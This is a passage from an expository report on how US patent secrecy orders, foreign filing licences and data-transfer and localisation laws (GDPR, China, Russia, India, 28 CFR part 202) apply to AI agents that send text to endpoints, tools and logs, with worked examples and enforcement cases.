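Export control applies to content, so a controlled heat treatment for a bracket stays controlled whichever file describes it. US patent law adds two restrictions that work differently. A secrecy order covers a particular invention and can forbid the inventor to describe it even to an American colleague. The foreign filing licence requirement applies to the act of filing a patent application abroad for an invention made in the United States. An agent that drafts patent applications may handle text that is subject to all three restrictions.

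### How an order arises

A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the patent office normally publishes the application. The office therefore screens new applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publication or a patent would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold both, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The office has little say in this decision, and a 1980 U.S. Congress report found that it could do little more than point out that an invention was already public.

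The screeners work from a list of sensitive technologies, and the current edition is classified. The 1971 edition is public, and Nestor points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026) that it includes solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents. An inventor with no government contract may not know that an order is coming.

In peacetime a secrecy order lasts for up to a year, and the office renews it for up to a year at a time if an agency says that the national interest still requires it. Examiners with security clearances assess the application in a secure location, according to the USPTO. If they reject it, the applicant must answer and appeal or lose the application, although nobody hears the appeal until the order ends. If they find it patentable, the office withholds the patent until then. The office does not forward an international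 application while the order is in force, and the application lapses if the order outlasts the treaty's time limit.

An applicant may therefore have years of drafting still to do on a text that it can show to almost nobody.

### What the order forbids

The people bound by an order may not disclose the invention, or unpublished details of it, to anyone who did not know of it before the order's date. The USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, a section of its examination manual, includes disclosures to the company's own employees in this ban. The order covers the invention in any form, including emails, laboratory notes and any other patent application that contains a significant part of it. A permit, either included in the order or granted on a later petition, can allow exceptions.

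The restrictions depend on the type of secrecy order. Type I orders cover unclassified technology that export law already controls. The holder may disclose the invention for "legitimate business purposes", including production and sale, if everyone involved knows of the order and the company has any export licence it needs. Complying with a Type I order therefore mostly means complying with export law, according to *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), an office paper posted online by the Federation of American Scientists. Type II orders cover classified or classifiable information whose owner has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner must handle it like other classified material, which rules out an ordinary commercial model.

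Type III secrecy orders cover cases that Types I and II do not, including a private inventor's work that the government would classify if it had a property interest in it. They forbid any new disclosure without the Commissioner's written consent, though the patent office often attaches a permit that relaxes this restriction.

An owner can lose the patent if a secrecy order is breached. Under section 182 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, the Commissioner may treat the invention as abandoned from the time of the violation, and the owner then loses any claim against the government for compensation. The section does not mention intent, so a careless disclosure could be enough. Wilful disclosure is also a crime.

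### Why a filing licence does not cover drafting

Anyone filing a patent application abroad for an invention made in the United States needs a licence unless six months have passed since the US filing. The US filing counts as a request for a licence, and a company that needs one sooner can petition for it. The patent office can also grant a licence retroactively for some foreign filings made in error.

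The licence also lets its holder send technical data abroad to prepare, file or pursue a foreign application. In guidance on AI tools, the USPTO (2024) repeated a 2008 warning that the licence does not authorise sending an invention abroad to prepare an application for filing in the United States. A company that wants to do this has to ask BIS about clearance.

A foreign filing licence authorises exports only for filing abroad. A supplier with a licence may send a sketch to a draughtsman in India for an application in Munich, but export controls apply as usual if the drawing is for a US application. A supplier that wants to file the drawings in both places could get a licence first and argue that the draughtsman was preparing the Munich application, but that argument looks weak if the US filing comes first.

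A foreign filing licence covers later amendments only if they don't change the general nature of the invention in a way that would call for a new security review. According to the 2024 guidance, AI systems sometimes add versions of an invention that the inventors never thought of. If an agent adds a military version while preparing the Munich text, the licence may not cover it.

### A drafting agent, before and after an order

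Suppose an engineer at the Ohio supplier invents a way to forge the titanium bracket with fewer internal cracks. The company's patent attorney gives the engineer's notes to an agent and asks it to draft a US patent application. The agent sends the notes to its inference endpoint and searches for prior art, meaning earlier publications that might show the invention isn't new. It sends a sketch to a drawing tool run by a company in India, which returns figures in the patent office's format. It then saves the draft in an online document store and writes a note to its own memory.

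No secrecy order exists yet, so the main question is export control. The endpoint and the document store raise the same issues as in the request for quotations. The sketch is production technology for a military aircraft part, so sending it to India needs an export licence, and a foreign filing licence would not help. The search is riskier than the buyer's search for delivery times because a good prior-art query describes exactly the feature the inventor believes is new.

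The attorney must review the application and sign it personally, because under the 2024 guidance an AI system cannot sign it or hold an account for the patent office's filing system. By the time the attorney reviews the text, it has already passed through every system on its route.

Four months later, a secrecy order arrives by letter. The examiner then rejects the application, and the attorney asks the agent to draft a reply.

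| Step | Type I order | Type III order without a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Notes to an American provider's endpoint, with only US staff | Probably allowed, if the provider knows of the order | Probably a breach without the Commissioner's consent |
| Prior-art query to a search company | Depends on the words, the servers and the staff | A breach if the query gives away unpublished details |
| Revised sketch to the Indian drawing tool | Needs an export licence | Needs consent as well as an export licence |
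| Revised sketch to a drawing firm in Ohio | Allowed for business purposes, if the firm knows of the order | A breach without consent |
| Draft to the online document store | Depends on where the store is and who can open it | A breach if unauthorised people can open it |

The entry for the endpoint under a Type III order is debatable. The provider might argue that the order forbids disclosure to a "person" and that only a machine reads the notes. A similar argument works quite well under the ITAR, where unused access is not a release. But the holder of a secrecy order must also store the invention so as to "prevent access by unauthorized persons", and a login that nobody uses could breach that duty.

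The supplier might also argue that the Indian company already knew of the invention when the order arrived, so it would learn nothing new from a revised sketch. The wording supports this for the draughtsman who drew the first version, but not for a colleague who takes over the job or for any new detail in the revision. The argument is weak for the model provider, where probably nobody read the notes the first time.

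### Whom the supplier may tell

A secrecy order does not change the text of the engineer's notes. They have no classification stamp, because Type I and Type III orders cover information that is not formally classified. According to a complaint in the 1991 paper, even a Type II order gave a classification level without marking which parts of the text were sensitive. The only sign of the order is a letter in the legal department, so a filter that looks for the word "secret" would miss it, as would an agent that reads its own note about the forging method a year later.

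Under the manual's rules on improper or inadvertent disclosure, the supplier may disclose the secrecy order to only some of the people who have the text. If it has revealed a significant part of the invention to a US citizen in the United States, before or after the order, it must promptly tell that person about the order and the penalties. If it has revealed the invention to someone in a foreign country, or to a foreign national in the United States, it must not mention the order. It must instead send the patent office the date, the recipient's name and address, what it disclosed and any export authorisation it had.

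So the supplier must tell an American at the drawing firm in Ohio about the secrecy order but must not tell the company in India, even if it wants that company to delete the sketch. It could presumably ask for deletion under the contract without giving a reason, though a sudden request about one sketch would hint at the reason. The rule also differs from export law, which counts a permanent resident as a US person. A permanent resident is still a foreign national, and so seems to be among those the supplier must not tell.

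When a secrecy order permits a disclosure, it usually requires that the recipient be told about the order. A wartime order in the files of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, let inventors share their work with the "minimum necessary number" of trusted people on government projects if they told those people about the order. A Type I order has a similar condition for disclosures to business partners.

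The rules on secrecy orders were not written with agents in mind. An agent is not a person, so the supplier breaks no rule merely by telling it that an invention is under a secrecy order. But anything the supplier tells the agent goes into its working text, which is sent to the endpoint and the logging service. If a foreign engineer then reads the log, the supplier has told a foreign national about the order. It is safer to have ordinary software block the files without explaining why to the model. Someone who knows about the order still has to find every copy, including any note in the agent's memory.

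The reporting duty is also awkward. The supplier may know the Indian company's address, but if that company's tool passes sketches to a subcontractor, the supplier has to find out who else received them without explaining why.

A company can petition for a general permit to cover repeated, routine disclosures. It must usually show that the recipients have security clearances, which an ordinary model provider could hardly do for everyone who can open its logs.

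### Two patent offices on AI drafting

The 2024 guidance is the US patent office's most direct treatment of the problem. It warns that AI tools may use servers outside the United States, so entering data could breach export rules or secrecy orders. Some uses by non-US persons may count as deemed exports even if the servers are in the United States. The guidance advises understanding a tool's terms of use, privacy policy and security practices before using it.

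That advice suits an attorney who types into a single program. An agent may call a dozen tools, each with its own terms.

The Federal Register, where the US government publishes its notices, showed no withdrawal of the guidance as of June 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that the guidance cites as background, but this matters little because the guidance never had the force of law. It restates duties that come from the patent statute and regulations. The office described secrecy orders and filing licences in much the same way in its April 2026 notice.

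On 31 March 2026, China's patent office, the CNIPA, issued a warning prompted by weak default security settings in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and in similar tools. The warning lists excessive permissions, security holes and malicious plugins, any of which could leak the technical description of an invention. A leak could make the invention unpatentable because it would no longer be new, or let somebody else file first. Applicants should ask whether their patent agency uses agents, and can complain and claim compensation if unauthorised use causes a leak.

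The National Law Review's *CNIPA Warns Against Using AI Agents Including OpenClaw in Drafting Patent Application* (2026) includes a translation of the CNIPA's warning, which is slightly milder than the headline suggests. The CNIPA tells patent agencies to be highly vigilant and not to use agents for dishonest applications, but it does not ban drafting with them or mention where the servers are. It is concerned about theft and lost novelty, while the US patent office is also concerned about exports that happen even when everything works properly.

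### How many orders there are, and whether they are justified

*Invention Secrecy Activity*, in which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces patent office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. Of the new orders, 145 were Type I and 102 were Type III. *Your patent sucks*, a video about the orders, gives the latest count as 6,543 for fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors. The video is an informal source, but its total matches the 102 new and 30 rescinded orders that *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a web article, gives for that year.

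Most secrecy orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. Private inventors received 76 in the five years to 2024, about 15 a year, while the patent office receives roughly 600,000 applications a year. The Ohio supplier is more likely than most companies to receive one because it makes military parts, but the chance for any one application is still low.

Nestor argues that the regime is partly obsolete and, for private inventors, constitutionally doubtful. The first argument is based on the America Invents Act, which took effect in 2013. Inventors could already apply for a US patent up to a year after making an invention public, and the Act widened this protection, especially for disclosures abroad. An inventor can now publish a design anywhere and file months later, when a secrecy order would achieve little. Nestor concedes that well-advised inventors who want foreign patents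 will usually keep quiet until they file, because many other countries are stricter about earlier disclosure. This concession weakens the argument considerably, since companies with valuable inventions tend to be well advised.

The constitutional argument is stronger because an order stops people from speaking in advance, which US courts call a prior restraint and presume to be invalid. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court would not let the government block newspapers from publishing its own classified history of the Vietnam War, whereas a private inventor's idea didn't come from the government at all. Yet courts have hardly considered the argument, partly because inventors face obstacles whether they sue during an order or after it ends. When the Damnjanovics, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force, the court dismissed their free speech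 claim because the order had already ended. Had they sued earlier, the government could have invoked state secrets. They settled their compensation claim for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

The argument for secrecy orders is that granting a patent would mean the government publishing instructions good enough for a skilled reader to build the device. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958, via OpenJurist), the appeals court described the Act's purpose as continuing in peacetime a power that had previously existed only in war. The statute also offers compensation, though a congressional committee called that right "more illusory than real". Nestor accepts that some threats are serious enough to justify an order and that the Act as a whole may be constitutional. The argument about government publication justifies withholding a patent better than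 it justifies silencing an inventor who wants to publish without the government's help.

Britain's patent office can also prohibit publication and disclosure of an application, and residents need permission to file abroad before filing in Britain if the invention is military or if publishing it could harm national security or public safety. China requires a secrecy examination before anyone files abroad for an invention made there, and refuses a Chinese patent to those who skip it. The US has reciprocal security agreements with 18 countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan. An applicant under a Type I secrecy order may be able to file in those countries through the agency that requested the order.

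Britain also released its list of sensitive technologies in 2008, with few deletions. Nestor wants the US to publish at least part of its own list to give inventors some warning. The usual objection is that an adversary could piece together weaknesses from harmless-looking entries. A published list would let the Ohio supplier check the engineer's notes while it can still keep them in-house, before the agent's first tool call.

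## Data localisation, residency and transfer restrictions

Few companies make military parts or receive secrecy orders, but almost any agent that reads email or customer records handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The best-known limits on sending it abroad are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR applies throughout the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It also covers companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The Ohio supplier's office in Toulouse must follow it when handling staff and customer records.

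### What "your data stays in Europe" can mean

A salesperson who promises that a customer's data stays in Europe may be referring to a law, a contract or a server setting, none of which determines what a foreign government can demand.

Some localisation rules allow copies of the data to leave the country. For example, a company that has stored Russian citizens' personal data in Russia, as the rule there requires, can send a copy abroad if it meets further conditions.

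A transfer restriction, such as the GDPR's, sets conditions for sending data abroad but doesn't generally require storing it at home. A French company may keep all its customer records in Japan if it meets the conditions. An agent can therefore break a transfer restriction by sending a copy of the data abroad in a tool call, even if the original file stays where it was.

A residency setting is a provider's contractual or technical commitment to store or process data in a chosen region. It can help a customer comply with a law, but what it covers depends on the provider's wording.

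Compelled access is a government's power to make a provider hand over data wherever it is stored. The CLOUD Act gives US authorities this power over American providers, so choosing a Frankfurt data centre doesn't put the data out of their reach. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but that this had never happened. European governments have similar powers. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have let judicial authorities in one member state order providers that serve the EU to produce data, wherever they store it.

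### The European test for a transfer

The GDPR does not define "transfer". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, set out a test for it in its *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators generally follow them.

The test uses two legal roles. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. A transfer takes place if all three of these conditions hold:

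1. The GDPR applies to a controller or processor, the "exporter", for the processing in question.
2. The exporter sends the data to a different controller or processor, the "importer", or makes it available to one in some other way.
3. The importer is outside the EEA, even if the GDPR applies to it there too, or is an international organisation.

Whether a transfer has occurred does not depend on what the exporter knew or intended. If a company's agent picks a translation service in Singapore and sends it a customer's letter, the company has made a transfer, even if nobody at the company knew where the service was.

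The second condition is broad. The EDPB's examples of making data available include creating an account, granting access rights and giving someone the password to a file. Displaying data on a screen in another country is also enough. Under US export law, a foreign administrator's unused login is not a release, but a European regulator could find that a company made data available by providing the login. Because the importer is an organisation, sending text to a foreign company's server can be a transfer even if no employee sees it.

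In other ways the test is narrower than the American one. It requires two separate parties, so a company that processes data on its own machines abroad makes no transfer. The EDPB gives the example of George, who works for a Polish company and opens its database from his laptop on a business trip abroad. George is part of the company, so no transfer occurs. If an agent on that laptop sends a customer's record to a local translation company, the Polish company makes a transfer. Companies in the same corporate group can count as separate parties, so an Irish subsidiary that puts staff records in its foreign parent's database makes a transfer.

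A company must protect the data even if it makes no transfer. The EDPB says that even then a controller may conclude that processing in a particular country would be unlawful, for instance because the authorities there have excessive access to data, and may forbid employees to take laptops there.

### How a transfer becomes lawful

The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Britain, Japan and South Korea have one. An agent can send data to a processor in Japan much as it could to one in Spain, although the company still needs a lawful reason for the processing and a contract with the processor.

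For most other countries, companies use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission has written in advance. The clauses have a module for each combination of controller and processor, so the parties have to know which role each has. The GDPR also allows other safeguards, including rules that bind a whole corporate group, and has exceptions for specific situations, such as sending a guest's name to a hotel abroad. Regulators read the exceptions narrowly, and a company whose agent uses the same foreign service every day would struggle to rely on them.

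A contract can't stop a foreign government from ordering the importer to hand over the data. In its 2020 *Schrems II* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice therefore required exporters to check whether the importer can keep its promises under local law. Companies do this in a transfer impact assessment, which describes the data, the recipient, and the laws and practices of the recipient's country. If the protection is inadequate, the exporter has to add safeguards or stop the transfer.

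Encryption is the usual additional safeguard, but it cannot protect text while a model is processing it. In its recommendations on supplementary measures, the EDPB considered a cloud provider that needs unencrypted data in a country whose authorities have excessive powers, and could not think of an effective technical measure. An ordinary inference endpoint also needs unencrypted data, so the legality of sending personal data to one depends mostly on the destination country's law.

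The GDPR's conditions also cover onward transfers, in which the first recipient passes the data to someone else. Under the standard contractual clauses, a processor may do this only on the controller's documented instructions and only if the next recipient is subject to suitable protection. A French company that has signed these clauses with an American agent vendor still has to know about the Indian search service that the vendor's sub-agent uses.

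### The EU-US framework in late 2026

The EU's adequacy decision for the United States covers only part of the American economy. Under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, American companies can certify that they follow a set of privacy principles, and European companies can then send them data without standard clauses. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports more than 3,700 participants in November 2026. A small American company that runs a tool listed in a public directory may not be one of them.

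The Court of Justice struck down both earlier agreements, Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield, because of US surveillance laws and the lack of remedies for Europeans. The present framework added a Data Protection Review Court, which hears complaints about surveillance and sits within the US executive branch. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the adequacy decision, but the court refused in September 2025. Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic Data Transfers* (2025) explains that foreign protection must be substantially equivalent to the EU's but need not be identical. Latombe appealed in October 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*, 2025), and the Court of Justice had not ruled by mid-November 2026.

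A second threat came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the framework against companies, and the EU's adequacy decision describes the agency as independent. Within hours, noyb, the campaign group founded by Max Schrems, who won both earlier cases, argued that the framework had collapsed. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), the group counts 259 places where the European Commission relied on the FTC.

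That number shows how often the FTC appears in the decision, but is weaker evidence of whether the decision would survive without an independent FTC. Still, the GDPR requires the Commission to consider independent supervision, among other things. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), raised the ruling with the Commission on 31 July in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*. Her letter asked for a review but not for suspension, according to PPC Land's *EDPB puts EU-US data pact in doubt* (2026).

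US and EU officials defend the framework. Alex Greenstein, who directs it at the US Commerce Department, says that the FTC must still enforce the law, and that a complaint reaches the FTC only after going through the company, an independent complaints body and arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission says that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and doesn't affect other transfer tools. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* (Propp and Swire, 2026), a contributed opinion piece, rejects the claim that the ruling destroys the surveillance complaints mechanism.

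Klingvall's reassurance about other transfer tools holds for the FTC ruling, but may not hold if Latombe wins. Latombe's case challenges the review court and bulk collection by US intelligence agencies. Companies that use standard clauses for transfers to the US have to assess the same surveillance laws, and since 2023 the EDPB has let them rely on the Commission's findings. If the Court of Justice rejects those findings, a company that switches from the framework to the clauses will have to explain why its own assessment differs.

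Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) says the Commission is unlikely to repeal its decision, but that the appeal gives the Court of Justice a chance to strike it down. The framework is valid for now, and a European company may rely on it to send personal data to a certified American endpoint. When the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, it gave companies no grace period. After a similar judgment, an agent would keep sending data to American tools unless someone had already decided what it should do instead.

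### An agent that schedules an appointment

In an article for the IAPP, Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University and former adviser to Britain's privacy regulator, describes an agent that handles a user's email and calendar. Asked to arrange a follow-up with a Dr Rossi, the agent reads recent messages and checks travel time with a map service. It uploads the doctor's last message to an outside summariser to extract possible dates, and uses a translation service outside the EEA for an Italian phrase. It also stores searchable versions of the message and invitation so that it can recognise similar tasks later. When the appointment clashes with a union meeting, it has a plugin negotiate a new time with the attendees.

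Suppose the user works for a company in Lyon that is a controller under the GDPR, and the translation service is a separate organisation outside the EEA. If the phrase contains personal data, all three conditions hold and the company has made a transfer. If the agent sends only "next Tuesday before lunch", with nothing that identifies anyone, the service has probably received no personal data. But the model may send the whole message for context, including the doctor's and patient's names. The amount of text the model copies into the call can therefore determine whether the company makes no transfer or an unlawful one.

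The most detailed European guidance on such cases is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. It classifies outside services by what an agent exchanges with them. If an agent asks for opening hours and the service can't link the question to a person, the service has no data protection role. If the agent sends personal information for the service to translate, store or analyse, the service usually acts as a processor. Other exchanges, such as a clinic's claim to an insurer, pass data from one controller to another. On this approach, the translation service in the Lyon case is a processor, and the company needed a processing contract and a basis for the transfer before the call.

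Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, summarises the AEPD's guidance as treating the agent as a technical means of processing. The organisation that deploys it remains responsible, even when the agent acts autonomously. Under the guidance, the controller has to document the data flows, identify each third party and its role, and tell the people concerned about new recipients. If an agent causes additional transfers, the company must meet the GDPR's conditions and list the destination countries in its records. If the company can't do this, it should consider redesigning the agent or choosing another type.

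This is hard to do for a tool that the agent chooses during the task. In Navaie's example, the company's impact assessment left out the translation service, and nobody had decided whether the summariser was a processor or a controller. The company can't sign standard clauses in the second between the model's choice and the tool call, and signing them the next day would not make the earlier transfer lawful. If the service is in Japan, the adequacy decision covers the transfer, but the company still lacks a processing contract. If it is in a country without an adequacy decision, the same transfer is a breach.

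Navaie proposes a register that works out each tool's role when the agent calls it and ties the tool to a contract and transfer basis that lawyers have checked in advance. The AEPD recommends a catalogue of approved services that also serves as a whitelist. A fixed list is easier to defend, because a tool's legal role can depend on what its operator does with the data, which a register can't detect. But a list goes out of date, since an approved translation tool may change its model provider without changing its name or address. The AEPD also says a software update can lead to uncontrolled international transfers, so the controller should decide when updates go live.

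Perhaps the best and simplest advice in the guidance is that an agent should request only the data it needs. To check whether an employee is on an event's guest list, for example, it could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list, so the other guests' data never moves.

### An EU endpoint run by an American company

A European company that chooses an endpoint in Frankfurt may still make a transfer without realising it, depending on which company operates the endpoint and who can reach the data.

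The EDPB gives the example of a Danish company that hires an EU-based processor whose parent company is outside the EU. The processor handles the data only in the EU, and nobody outside the EU, including the parent, has access to it. Giving the data to the processor is not a transfer, even if foreign law could force the processor to hand it over. If the processor obeys such an order, that disclosure is a transfer. If it does so against the Danish company's instructions, it becomes a controller in its own right, with a controller's liabilities.

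The Danish company still has to check the provider before it signs, because the GDPR lets it use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the EDPB says that foreign law can put a processor's reliability in doubt. The company has to consider the possibility of a US order, but that possibility alone does not make every American-owned endpoint in Europe unlawful.

The position is different if a company in California with no European establishment runs the same Frankfurt server from California. The importer is then outside the EEA, although the data is stored inside it. The two endpoints may look identical to an agent, with the same region name and the same model.

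### Support staff who read data from abroad

The EDPB treats remote support as a transfer if a separate company outside the EEA provides it, even if the data stays on a disk in Europe. In one of its examples, a processor in a third country accesses data stored in the EU to support its European customers. This counts as a transfer from each customer to the processor.

For an agent, this mostly concerns logs. Suppose the French company's agent runs entirely on European servers, but a contractor in Manila investigates its failed tasks and opens a log containing a customer's complaint. The company needs a transfer basis for that access, as it would if the agent had sent the complaint to Manila. A list of the servers the agent contacts would not show the contractor's access.

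### Data that only passes through

Messages between Paris and Madrid can cross a cable or router in another country. If they are encrypted all the way, the router's operator cannot read them and is not really an importer. Britain's regulator distinguishes transit from transfer on similar grounds, and the EDPB accepts strong encryption as an effective safeguard for data that merely crosses a country.

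Some services that look like transit are processors. An agent may send its requests through a gateway that decrypts each one, chooses a model provider by price and forwards the text. The gateway's operator handles personal data on the company's behalf, so it is a processor. If the operator is outside the EEA, the company makes a transfer to it even when the agent and the model are both in Europe. The same applies to a relay that decrypts messages to determine which tool they are for.

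### A person's own agent

People may generally send their own data wherever they like. In the EDPB's example, Maria, who lives in Italy, types her address into the website of a clothing company outside the EU. This is not a transfer under the GDPR, because Maria is neither a controller nor a processor. The same should be true if an agent she runs on her own computer gives the shop her address. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, which would normally cover the agent's handling of her friends' messages in her inbox. The AEPD leaves domestic agents out of its guidance but notes that the law may still have implications for them.

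The answer changes if a company supplies Maria's agent as a service. Suppose an Italian firm runs the agent on its servers and has it send her messages to an American summariser. The better view is that the firm is the exporter, since it holds the data and chose the summariser, although it could argue that Maria gave the instruction and is sending her own data. The EDPB takes a similar approach to cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors. It regards data collected through them as coming from the website's operator and not directly from the visitor.

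The legal position is less clear if Maria installs the summariser herself from a public directory, because the firm has made the connection possible but has not chosen the destination. If Maria is a self-employed bookkeeper and the inbox contains her clients' accounts, she is a controller for those records and the household exemption does not apply.

### TikTok in Ireland and DeepSeek in South Korea

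In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million over remote access that the company's own documents failed to account for. Employees in China could open user data stored mainly in the United States and Singapore. Of the fine, €485 million was for unlawful transfers to China and €45 million was for failing to tell users about them properly.

TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses. The Commission found that it had failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate that the data had protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. TikTok's own assessment had identified Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage and intelligence that differed materially from European standards. Its 2021 privacy policy did not name China or explain the remote access, though the Commission accepted the disclosures in a later version. The Commission ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it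 did not bring its processing into compliance within six months. TikTok appealed the decision.

TikTok had told the inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025 it reported that it had discovered in February that some of the data had been on servers there, and the Commission opened a second inquiry in July. If a company with a large compliance department could be wrong about where its data was while under investigation on that question, a business that lets an agent pick tools from a directory is unlikely to know more about where its own data is.

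DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, launched its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025 and suspended new downloads the following month. In April the country's Personal Information Protection Commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing this in its privacy policy. It had also sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's parent, ByteDance.

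DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user interface, and that it had blocked the transfer of users' text on 10 April. The regulator saw no need for that transfer. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the text already sent and put its overseas transfers on a proper legal basis, but imposed no fine. An agent's working text is comparable to the text users type into a chatbot, but the agent also adds the contents of files.

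Both companies had designed the data flows themselves, so neither case shows how regulators will treat a destination that a model picked. Even if a transfer took place, whether a company can be fined for a breach it didn't know about depends on separate rules about fault.

### Four regimes outside Europe

| Regime | What it covers | Main restriction | How data can go abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Personal data, and "important data" whose leak could harm national security or the economy | Some large organisations must store data in China, and most sizeable exports need a legal mechanism | A government assessment for important data and large volumes of personal data; a standard contract or certification for smaller volumes; exemptions for some everyday uses |
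| Russia | Russian citizens' personal data | Companies must use databases in Russia when they collect it | The company notifies the regulator first, which can forbid or limit the transfer |
| India, payment data | Full details of payment transactions | Companies must store the data only in India | Processing abroad is allowed if the company then deletes the data there, within a day at most; a copy of a cross-border payment's foreign part may stay abroad |
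| United States, 28 CFR part 202 | Bulk sensitive data about Americans, and some government-related data in any quantity | A ban on some deals with "countries of concern" or people linked to them, and conditions on others | Mostly free to other countries, but a sale of data to other foreign buyers must forbid resale to a country of concern |

China's rules depend heavily on volume. Since 2024, most companies have needed a government assessment to send abroad the ordinary personal data of at least a million people in a calendar year, or the sensitive data of at least 10,000. For ordinary data on 100,000 to a million people, or sensitive data on fewer than 10,000, they can use a standard contract or certification. The certification rules took effect on 1 January 2026. A company need not treat data as "important" unless the authorities have told it to or published a notice to that effect. Letting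 someone abroad look up data stored in China also counts as an export, so China treats remote support from abroad much as Europe does.

Russia tightened its rule in July 2025 by expressly banning the use of foreign databases to collect its citizens' data. The rule applies at the moment of collection. An agent that interviews Russian job applicants and writes their answers straight into a document store in Ireland breaks the rule, even if it copies them to Moscow a minute later. If the company first collects the answers in a Moscow database, the agent can then send a copy to Ireland, provided the company has notified the regulator and no ban applies.

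An agent can break India's payment data rule by leaving copies of the data abroad. The central bank lets companies process payments abroad, but they must delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours of processing, whichever is earlier. Suppose an agent sends a disputed payment to a model in Singapore, and the provider keeps prompts for 30 days to detect abuse. Even if the model answers within seconds, the stored prompt misses the deadline. A note in the agent's long-term memory would miss it too if the memory is stored abroad.

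The US rule, which the Justice Department enforces, took effect in April 2025 and restricts data flows out of the United States to countries of concern, including China and Russia. It also covers transfers to "covered persons", such as a company at least half owned by one of these countries or by other covered persons, or an individual who mainly lives in one. Sending data to a translation server in Oregon that belongs to a Hong Kong company therefore falls under the rule, even though the data never leaves the United States.

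The rule bans selling Americans' bulk sensitive data to covered persons. It allows vendor, employment and some investment agreements with them if the American company follows security requirements set by the government's cybersecurity agency. A paid translation service would usually fall into this second category. A free tool from a public directory is harder to classify, because both categories are largely written for commercial exchanges.

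An agent can't take data outside the US rule by encrypting it or removing names, whereas encryption can take data outside US export law. The rule's thresholds also count everything sent over 12 months. They are 100 people for genetic data, 10,000 for personal financial data and 100,000 for combinations of ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device numbers. An agent that sends a covered vendor 50 new customers' bank details each working day reaches the financial threshold after 200 working days. No single tool call would look unusual, and the agent can't work out from the text available to it how many people's data earlier tasks have sent. China's annual totals create the same problem, so somebody has to keep a count outside the agent.

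These regimes can also conflict when a government orders a company to hand over data. China forbids organisations to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order is not in itself a legal basis for disclosure unless an international agreement supports it, though another basis may exist. A provider operating in several countries may receive an order it can't obey without breaking another country's law, and the customer whose agent chose that provider has little influence over the outcome.

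### For and against localisation laws

The strongest argument for localisation is that it keeps data where the regulator can inspect it. India's central bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to payment data, and a bank supervisor who has to ask a foreign court for transaction records during a fraud investigation may get them too late. The central bank enforced its localisation rule by barring Mastercard, American Express and Diners Club from signing up new Indian customers in 2021 until they complied.

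Governments also want protection against foreign surveillance and sanctions. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court. The worry is reasonable either way, but a law about where data is stored does little to address it, because US authorities can still give orders to an American company that runs the local data centre. Protection also requires a local operator, which is much more expensive.

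Localisation can also harm the people whose data it covers. *Data Nationalism* (2015), by the legal scholars Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê, argues that it makes domestic surveillance easier and can weaken security, because it takes away people's choice of provider. The argument is strongest for authoritarian states, where the local police may be a greater threat to a dissident than a foreign intelligence agency. Keeping all data in one country also concentrates physical risk. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let government data move to cloud servers abroad, and Russian missiles later hit a government data centre.

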